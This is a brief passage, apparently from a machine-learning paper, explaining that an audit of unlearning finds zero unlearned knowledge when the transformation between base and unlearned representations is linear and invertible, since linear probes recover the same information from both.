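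If f is linear and invertible, we can derive the result of this audit without an experiment. With Z as B and Z′ as U, linear classifiers can extract the same information from both, so all of that information counts as residual knowledge and the unlearned knowledge is zero.
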